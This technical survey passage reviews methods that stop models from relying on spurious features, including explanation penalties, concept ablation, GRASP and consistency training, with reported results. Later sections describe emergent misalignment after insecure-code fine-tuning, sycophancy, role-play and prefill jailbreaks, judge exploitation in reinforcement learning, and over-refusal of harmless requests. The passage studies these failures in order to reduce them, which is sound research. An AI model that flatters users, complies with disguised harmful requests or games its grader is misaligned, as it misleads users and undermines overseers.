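*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalizes attributions from contextual decomposition, which scores a whole group of features at once, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one feature. Contextual decomposition works layer by layer to split the model's output, before it is converted to probabilities, into β + γ, where β is the contribution of the chosen group and γ is everything else. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between β and a target set by the user, usually zero. Training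 doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, so it needs much less memory than penalizing gradients does.

Their medical example uses 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks by hand. On test images without patches, the decomposition penalty raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89, only slightly above the 0.88 achieved by simply leaving the patched images out of training. The gradient penalty lowered AUROC to 0.75, although memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from searching widely for good settings.

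The difference between the two penalties was clearest when the spurious feature was colour. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. An ordinary network and one trained with the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%. Rieger and colleagues used the decomposition penalty on the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and reached 31.0%, still far below what networks achieve on ordinary digits. On a version of Decoy MNIST, where the spurious feature stays in the corners, the gradient penalty scored 99.0% and the decomposition penalty 97.2%.

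### Flat at the training points and steep between them

A small gradient at every training example doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear model ignores the feature. Let s run from −1 for an answer with no citations to +1 for one that cites a source for every claim, and suppose that all thousand answers lie at one end or the other. Consider the grader

f = c + 3s − s³

The gradient of the grader's score with respect to sourcing is 3 − 3s², which is zero at s = −1 and s = 1, so the penalty is zero on all the training data. Yet the grader still follows "sourced means good" exactly, giving a correct unsourced answer 1 − 2 = −1 and an incorrect sourced one −1 + 2 = +1.

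Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same behaviour in a small network. Its decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved elsewhere. They also analysed a Gaussian process, a standard model of smooth random functions, and concluded that zero gradients at the training points suppress a feature everywhere only if the function is very smooth. Penalizing large parameters can make a network smoother, but it also limits how the network uses the core features.

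Their alternative is to perturb the irrelevant region during training and require the model to keep predicting the right label. If m is a mask that is 1 on irrelevant features, training minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m⊙ξ), y)

over perturbations ξ up to a chosen size, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. This resembles training on edits that keep the label, with an optimizer as the editor.

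Training with random perturbations of the irrelevant region works less well when that region is large. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label, and one core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that this training leaves the irrelevant features with a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, that weight is 50% for 10 irrelevant features and 99% for 990.

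Combining perturbations with the gradient penalty worked much better than using either alone. In a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, worst-group accuracy was 46% with the gradient penalty, 51% with worst-case perturbations, and 96% with both. On the skin images, the gradient penalty alone raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 63%.

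### Bounding the gradient around each example

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each example:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m⊙ξ)‖

For the grader above, the largest gradient is 0.57 within a distance of 0.1 of a training answer and 3 within a distance of 1, so the penalty is no longer zero.

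If the gradient on the masked features has length at most δ throughout the neighbourhood, then moving those features by up to ε changes the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to reach a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2). Their derivation assumes that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative, which is false in general, but the simpler bound doesn't need that assumption. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood, so ε must be large enough to span those features' realistic values.

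Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so the paper tries three approximations: random sampling, a gradient-based search, and interval arithmetic, which gives a guaranteed upper bound. As written in the paper, they measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. A linear grader has the same gradient everywhere, so it could rely on sourcing without penalty unless training also penalized the gradient at x itself.

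The worst-group accuracies, in percent, cover three datasets with artificial decoys and two with naturally occurring ones:

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Decoy film reviews | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Best earlier method | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
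| Robust, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Robust, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Robust, interval bound | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. In the table, the best robust variant for each dataset cuts worst-group errors by 25% to 56%, but which variant is best depends on the dataset, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for random sampling on the plant leaves. The interval bound is the strongest variant overall, but it is hard to scale, and the paper gives no results for it on the larger pretrained networks.

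One of their side experiments casts doubt on the older methods. On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy with the gradient penalty depended heavily on the penalty on parameter size and hardly at all on how many training images had masks. Some of the apparent learning from rationales may have come from a smoother model.

### Better attributions without better predictions

A penalty may move the attributions as intended without improving predictions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. They used a circular mask to label the edges of each image as irrelevant.

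Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.70 and the gradient penalty gave 0.57. GradMask, a related penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, gave 0.74. It lacks the factor that makes the original penalty vanish on inputs where the network gives both classes equal probability, which may partly explain the improvement. Scrambling the pixels outside the mask during training gave the best result, 0.77. Yet that network's gradients overlapped with the mask no better than the ordinary network's (0.38 against 0.40), while GradMask raised the overlap to 0.57.

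On a pneumonia task where the spurious feature was the direction of the X-ray, GradMask again produced the highest overlap, but its AUROC was 0.49, about chance. A model trained with a penalty on internal activations reached 0.68, with slightly lower overlap than ordinary training produced. Viviano and colleagues had initially expected attributions to reveal which models would generalize, but came to doubt this during the project.

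The most systematic test is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), which uses images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset pasted onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The task is to name the item of clothing, and the item's outline serves as the rationale. The spurious feature is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set, the feature is random.

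They compared four additions to the ordinary loss. Here E is the outline as a mask, and a is the attribution map, scaled to sum to 1:

| Objective | Added loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Prediction loss on the item alone, against a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Distance from a uniform prediction when the item is covered up |
| Invariance | Σ a(1 − E), the share of attribution outside the item |
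| Alignment | 1 − cos(a, E) |

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the images the model trains on. The invariance and alignment objectives act only on the attributions, so invariance, despite its name, doesn't require the model's output to stay the same.

The attribution penalties raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted test set by only 1.6 points at most. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Even these gains are probably optimistic because, according to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ from five values by accuracy on the shifted test set, which a developer could not do. However, an appendix mentions the validation set instead.

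They also tested each model on the item alone and on the spurious feature alone to see which it relied on. The sufficiency objective shifted reliance towards the item most clearly for the corner square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the label. Its effect was weak for the tint, because the tint stays on the item when the item is cut out. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the benefits of all four objectives didn't reliably add up when they were combined. The results above are for ResNet-18. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same pattern, though it started with higher accuracy and had less to gain.

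The attribution gains were also partly specific to the measure used in training. They carried over well to other gradient-based attributions, but less well to methods that hide parts of the image and observe the output. In one case, with a corner square that matched the label 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and attributions, but the attributions became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the attributions towards the item more than it had shifted the model's actual reliance. The ordinary model's attributions correctly pointed at the square, which that model used to make its predictions.

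Results on graph-structured data are more encouraging. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), most models scored near chance on one synthetic task without supervised explanations and did much better with them. The models were trained without early stopping to expose their reliance on the spurious feature, and this choice also left more room for improvement.

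### What the annotator has to mark

All of these methods need a mask for each annotated input. For images, a program can sometimes draw the mask, as with the coloured patches. For text, *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used grammar to mark the words that reveal what a chatbot user wants, chiefly the main verb and its object. People who saw only the marked words chose the right category for 96% to 98% of a sample. Training models to focus on those words improved agreement with the marks by 3% to 4%, but given Dembinsky and colleagues' results, that alone is weak evidence of better reasoning.

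Ghitu and colleagues found that 20% of the masks could be enough for their method. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also suppressed core features, while masks that were too small did little. An annotator who is unsure should therefore mark only what is clearly irrelevant. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that when the set of masks is incomplete, a model may rely more on the spurious features that nobody marked.

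A weak supervisor could mark or delete the citations in an answer without knowing whether the answer is correct. But they could not mark its length or flattering tone, because those are properties of the whole text. The same limit explains the poor results for colour and tint. A spurious feature can also lie inside the relevant region, where a mask cannot separate it from the core feature.

Ross and colleagues tried to reduce the annotator's job to choosing among models. They trained a model without any masks, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second model with a penalty on its gradients for those features, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on digits without squares. The procedure produces several models that fit the training data using different features, and someone who understands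 the task must still decide which model uses the right ones.

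## Removing unwanted features inside the model

A mask can't mark some properties, such as an answer's flattering tone. Such a property may still correspond to a concept direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that matches something a person would recognize. A developer who finds that direction can remove it or train the model not to use it.

### Finding a concept direction

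Let h be the list of activations that one layer produces for an input. If the developer has examples with and without the property, they can find the property's direction by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that uses h to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) uses a support vector machine as the probe.

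Two other methods need no labels for the property. Principal component analysis (PCA) can take the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations on many texts, and find the few directions that account for most of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here b is a constant, the dₖ are the dictionary's directions, and the coefficients zₖ are called latents. Most latents are zero for any one input. The dictionary can have more than 60,000 directions. With either method, a person decides what a direction stands for by reading the texts that score highest on it.

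### What the projection does to similarity

To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, the model replaces h with

h − (v·h)v

If h and g are the activations for two inputs, removing the unit vector v from both changes their inner product from h·g to h·g − (v·h)(v·g). Their components along v no longer affect how similar the two inputs are.

In the toy model of the thousand answers, h = (c, 2s), and sourcing lies along the direction v = (0, 1). Projecting out v reduces the kernel from cc′ + 4ss′ to cc′. A correct sourced answer's similarity to a correct unsourced one rises from −3 to +1, and its similarity to an incorrect sourced one falls from +3 to −1.

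This works only if v is accurate, and a probe can miss the true direction even when it classifies well. Suppose sourcing adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both contain the same background noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the true direction (1, 0). Projecting out (1, −1) leaves part of the sourcing signal behind. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured the error by adding a known feature to images and recording how the activations moved. Directions from common probes had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average movement. A direction computed from the correlation between activations and concept labels, which amounts to the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, scored above 0.9.

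When the property correlates with a core feature, projecting out the difference of means also removes some of that core feature. In the thousand answers, the sourced ones are also mostly correct, so the difference of means is (1.8, 4), which includes some correctness. After the projection, the remaining feature is about ±1.73 for the 50 exceptions but only ±0.09 for the other 950 answers, so correctness has almost disappeared from 95% of the data.

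Pairs of inputs that differ only in the unwanted property avoid this problem. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) computed the mean-based direction for a green box in pictures of birds. Its cosine similarity with the true change was 0.82 when they used pairs with and without the box, and 0.56 with ordinary subsets of the data. The pairs are counterfactual edits, so finding an accurate direction may require some of the same work as the methods that train on edits.

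### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues used these directions to build a family of corrections for image classifiers, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The user labels which images contain the unwanted feature, such as a watermark, and the method estimates v from the labeled images.

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It replaces h with

h − v(v·(h − z))

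where z is the average activation of images without the feature. Every image then has the same value along v, and that value is typical of clean images. Anders and colleagues point out that this relies on a strong assumption, that the model encodes all other concepts in directions orthogonal to v.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes z from images that do contain the feature. In the running example, every answer would look sourced to the later layers. The old classifier would accept incorrect answers too, so A-ClArC needs fine-tuning, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. During fine-tuning, sourcing no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use other features.

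Dreyer and colleagues added a third version, RR-ClArC, which penalizes the model's sensitivity to the direction:

(∇ₕf · v)²

RR-ClArC applies the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to an internal layer instead of the input. The layers below must stay frozen during fine-tuning so that v continues to represent the same feature. The penalty can handle features that no mask can isolate, such as brightness. In one test, brightness in hand X-rays was correlated with one age group, and a classifier scored 49.8% when every test image was brightened. The input penalty left that score unchanged, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%.

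RR-ClArC can also target a single class. Dreyer and colleagues put timestamps on photographs of tench, a fish, and then corrected the model. Both older versions lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which need similar features, but RR-ClArC did not when it penalized only the model's output for "tench".

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

ClArC's user must already know the unwanted feature and label examples of it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, starts without that knowledge:

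1. Find candidate directions in a language model's activations, using PCA or a sparse autoencoder.
2. Have a person or another model read the texts that score highest on each one and judge which concepts are undesired.
3. Fine-tune on the unmodified data while projecting out the undesired directions at every step.
4. Remove the projections and use the model normally.

During fine-tuning, anything the model writes along a removed direction has no effect on later layers. Training therefore can't lower the loss by strengthening the unwanted concept or by making later layers rely on it. kh4dien and colleagues found the directions using only the training data and the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts.

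They tested CAFT on three tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but a link between gender and profession also gives the right answer in all the training data. That link is inverted in the test data. In the second, each prompt contains two multiple-choice questions, on topics such as sports and grammar, and the model must learn to answer one and ignore the other. Both questions have the same correct choice throughout training but different ones in the test.

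Ordinary fine-tuning generalized wrongly on the pronoun task and on most versions of the double question. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and it worked better with sparse autoencoders than with PCA. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the method eliminated the gender correlation completely but succeeded in only 10 of 16 double-question scenarios. One of the failures kh4dien and colleagues describe paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. They found it hard to isolate features for two such closely related grammatical concepts.

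The third task concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers wanted the model to learn to write the insecure code without learning to give the harmful answers. Some of the directions they chose to remove were active on text about violence, illegal activities or secrets.

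With PCA directions, CAFT reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Removing random directions or the highest-ranked ones helped less than removing directions a person had chosen. Models trained on fewer examples gave more misaligned answers than CAFT models for the same amount of insecure code. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a tenfold reduction, with no loss of performance on the training task.

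Both parts of that summary are inexact. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) report that the Qwen model's misalignment was 4.0% without CAFT and 0.5% with it, an eightfold reduction. At rates this low, a handful of answers can change the ratio considerably. They also report that the share of insecure code the model writes when asked fell from 93.9% to 84.8%.

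### Recognizing a concept instead of naming it

CAFT requires less from the supervisor than most of the earlier methods. Suppose that, of the thousand answers, every correct one cited sources and no incorrect one did. Reweighting and group DRO would then have no counterexamples to upweight. CAFT doesn't need counterexamples or a list of spurious features. The supervisor only has to recognize an unwanted concept in texts that express it, and a weak supervisor can see that texts contain citations without knowing which are correct.

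The supervisor must also leave the correctness direction intact, which is hard. If correctness and sourcing always go together in training, the answers that score highest on either direction will all be both correct and sourced. Only texts from outside the training data can then show which direction is which. Even with those texts, a supervisor who can't judge correctness might not recognize its direction.

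Interpreting the directions also takes a lot of manual work. kh4dien and colleagues tried having language models do it, but people did it better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT needs a new sparse autoencoder and new human interpretation for each model. It recommends stopping fine-tuning early instead, which it tested on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The autoencoder objection doesn't apply to PCA, which worked better for emergent misalignment.

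### Replications and rivals in 2026

Two independent studies support the central result. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed one direction from the model's activations while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The direction was the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. They ran this experiment only once.

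Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified persona directions before any fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and used the differences in activation to define the directions. Projecting out these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But projecting out the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

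Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a smaller model on bad medical advice. When they steered it away from the misaligned direction during training, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, in all three runs. They conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy. However, steering subtracts a fixed amount along the direction, and training can compensate by adding more, which remains when the steering stops. CAFT uses a projection, which discards whatever the model adds along the direction, so this experiment is weak evidence against CAFT.

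Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to the projection for a different reason. A pretrained model may need the unwanted feature for legitimate purposes, so they want to remove its new link to the task and keep the feature. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and takes the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix. This is a matrix uvᵀ, where the unit vector v describes what the layer reads and u what it writes. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again, replacing each gradient G with

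G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along uvᵀ. The new training can't strengthen that link, but whatever the pretrained model had along it stays in place.

For the insecure-code task, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list these results (in percent):

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
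| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

After two passes through the data, GRASP does better than CAFT with PCA on both measures. It needs a third pass to overtake CAFT with sparse autoencoders on the coding task, so longer training may explain part of that lead. Nadaf also tried projecting weight gradients, using directions taken from activations, and found no effect (26.6% misaligned against 26.7%). The two studies used different models and chose directions differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

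GRASP needs no labels because it assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights in one consistent direction, and more strongly than the task does, while a complex task spreads its effect over many directions. If the core feature is simpler than the spurious one, GRASP could remove the core feature instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them, so the method still needs a supervisor's judgement.

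*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a projection. It selects 20 sparse autoencoder latents that can both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any movement of these latents in the harmful direction relative to the original model. Penalizing latents selected using financial advice data reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subject areas.

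With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the affected model again and found new latents in the same layer that could steer it towards misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with CAFT may similarly learn to bypass the projection or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody anticipated.

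### Nonlinear and entangled features

Some properties may have no single direction to remove. If citations moved the activations one way in history answers and the opposite way in science answers, the average difference would be zero and a developer would find no direction to remove. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that adding a direction changes behaviour unreliably when the direction varies between individual examples. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead describes activations by local regions, which steered models better than sparse autoencoders or mean differences in most settings. Both results suggest that a single direction can be too simple a description, though neither is about removal during training.

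When a direction for the unwanted feature exists, useful features may share it. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' tests, P-ClArC reduced a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes horses by the hurdles they jump over. Removing the direction for hurdles also weakens the direction for stripes, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses.

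Reactive ClArC applies the projection only under a chosen condition, for instance when the model predicts "horse" or when a detector finds a hurdle. The model can then still use stripes to recognize zebras. The user now has to know both which feature is spurious and for which classes, since the same feature can be spurious for one class and a core feature of another.

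## Consistency training in language models

Consistency training starts from the prompt, so it doesn't require finding a concept direction inside the model, as removing one does. A developer copies a question, adds something irrelevant to the copy, such as the user's opinion about the answer, and trains the model to respond to the copy as it responds to the original. The copy is a counterfactual edit that keeps the label, with the model's own answer to the original question used in place of a supplied label.

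So far, researchers have mainly used the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to put agreeing with their users ahead of accuracy. For example, a model that answers a question correctly may give a wrong answer if the user suggests one.

### Matching the output

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output-level version, known as BCT. Let x be the original or "clean" prompt and x′ the "wrapped" copy with the addition. BCT samples a response y from the model given x, before any training. It then minimizes

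−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the response's t-th token (a word or part of one). This is ordinary fine-tuning on an unusual pairing of prompt and response.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of general instructions that the model had answered itself. In each wrapped prompt, the user suggested an answer chosen at random. Random suggestions carry no information, so the best policy is to ignore them. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

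"Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought" measures how much more often a model chooses a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushes it toward that answer. On tasks outside the training data, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut this difference from 23% to 3%, while further training on clean prompts alone cut it only to 16%. Across eight other kinds of influence that were not used in BCT, the average fell from 43% to 27%.

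How far the correction generalizes seems to depend on which prompts the model treats as similar. When asked "Are you sure?", the original model abandoned 50% of its correct answers, compared with 17% after BCT. But when the model compared two texts, swapping their order still changed its verdict 49% of the time, compared with 51% before BCT. BCT can't train against order effects directly, because it needs a prompt without the bias, and any prompt with two texts has to put one of them first.

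### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added activation consistency training (ACT), which minimizes

average over layers l and positions t of ‖h_θ,l,t(x′) − h_θ₀,l,t(x)‖²

Here h is the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and θ₀ is the set of model parameters before training. The second term is fixed, so training can only move the wrapped prompt's activations towards the clean prompt's.

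The idea came from an experiment without any training. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. When they copied activations at only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

ACT compares the two prompts only over their shared ending, because comparing all positions led to erratic behaviour. If the added text comes last, the shared ending can be as short as a single end marker, which leaves ACT little to compare.

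### Fresh targets and sycophancy results

Irpan and colleagues argue against fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers, because such answers go stale when the developer's guidelines change or when the new model is more capable than whoever wrote them. Fine-tuning on answers that the model has just produced avoids both problems and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

Their experiments compared BCT and ACT with two baselines: direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its clean answer to its wrapped one, and fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each cell gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on the unmodified questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

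| Model | Untrained | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
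| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT gained 10 to 12 points on the three larger Gemma models without reducing accuracy. On Gemini, the strongest model, BCT gained only three points and ACT less than one, and ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Training on the old answers seriously harmed Gemini's performance. Every suggestion in this test is wrong, so a model that learned to treat users' suggestions as wrong would score as well as one that learned to ignore them.

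### Disguised harmful requests

The same method applies to a harmful request and a copy that hides it behind role-play or other framing. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 per model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results in percent were:

| Training | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered harmless requests, XSTest | Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak |
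|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Old answers (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The first two columns show results on disguised harmful requests, and the last two show results on harmless requests that look harmful. BCT nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm but also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. This is unsurprising, because every wrapped prompt in the training data called for a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing anything with elaborate framing. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help. The old answers did less harm this time, perhaps because they came from a model only one generation older.

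### Other internal targets

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match two other internal quantities: the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, compared by cosine distance, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. Averaged over five models, matching attention weights removed about 98% of the influence of a user's suggestion, and matching feed-forward activations removed about 81%. Both did better than BCT.

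Internal targets work less well when the problem develops during a reply or conversation. Some attacks supply the first words of the model's reply so that it continues complying. BCT eliminated the extra compliance this caused, while the internal methods had almost nothing to match. Gautam and colleagues also studied Gemma 3 27B's tendency to produce distressed text after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT almost stopped this, but all three internal methods made it worse.

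Training against one problem can worsen another. After BCT to reduce distress, the same model complied with 87% of disguised harmful requests, up from 49%, apparently because it had learned to stay calm and keep helping. BCT on disguised harmful requests did not reduce compliance with them, which was 51% after training, but it more than halved the influence of users' suggestions.

### Training on the model's current answers

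BCT's targets are fresh when training starts but then stay fixed. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model being trained write a new response y to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that response as if it had seen the clean prompt. For each token, the difference is

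δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_θ₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and training lowers its average. If the user's opinion raises the probability of answering "C" from 10% to 60%, then δ = ln 6 ≈ 1.8 for that token, and training makes "C" less likely.

Across three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. BCT against sycophancy also lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about seven. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues found no comparable loss from BCT, so the loss may depend on the model or the training settings.

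Han and colleagues also trained an attacker against each defended model. Models trained on-policy resisted about 99% of its attempts. The paper reports 87% for BCT in the abstract but about 95% in the results, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### Anchor invariance regularization

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply consistency training to reinforcement learning, where some rewards are more reliable than others. They write each task in several versions. A simple rule can grade the multiple-choice and true/false versions, which they call anchors. A language model has to judge the open-ended versions, and training can exploit the judge's mistakes.

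An obvious approach is to penalize differences in risk between versions, as V-REx does between environments. Let Rₐ be the anchor's risk (its average reward with the sign reversed) and Rₒ the open-ended version's. The objective is

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

and its gradient is

½[1 − λ(Rₒ − Rₐ)]∇Rₐ + ½[1 + λ(Rₒ − Rₐ)]∇Rₒ

Suppose the anchor's risk is 0.1, the open-ended version's is 0.5, and λ = 5. The first bracket is 1 − 2 = −1 and the second is 3. Training moves against the gradient, so the negative bracket pushes the anchor's risk up. This happens because the penalty depends only on the gap between the two risks, and doing worse on the reliably graded anchor closes that gap just as well as doing better on the open-ended version. The first bracket is negative whenever λ exceeds 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ), which is 2.5 here. Below that value, the penalty only weakens the pressure to lower the anchor's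 risk.

Anchor invariance regularization (AIR) changes the penalty to

λ(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])²

where sg, the stop-gradient, tells the optimizer to treat Rₐ as a constant. The full gradient becomes

½∇Rₐ + [½ + 2λ(Rₒ − Rₐ)]∇Rₒ

With the same numbers, the coefficients are 0.5 and 4.5, so the penalty acts only on the open-ended version. The anchor can still get worse because both versions share the model's parameters, but the penalty no longer favours that outcome.

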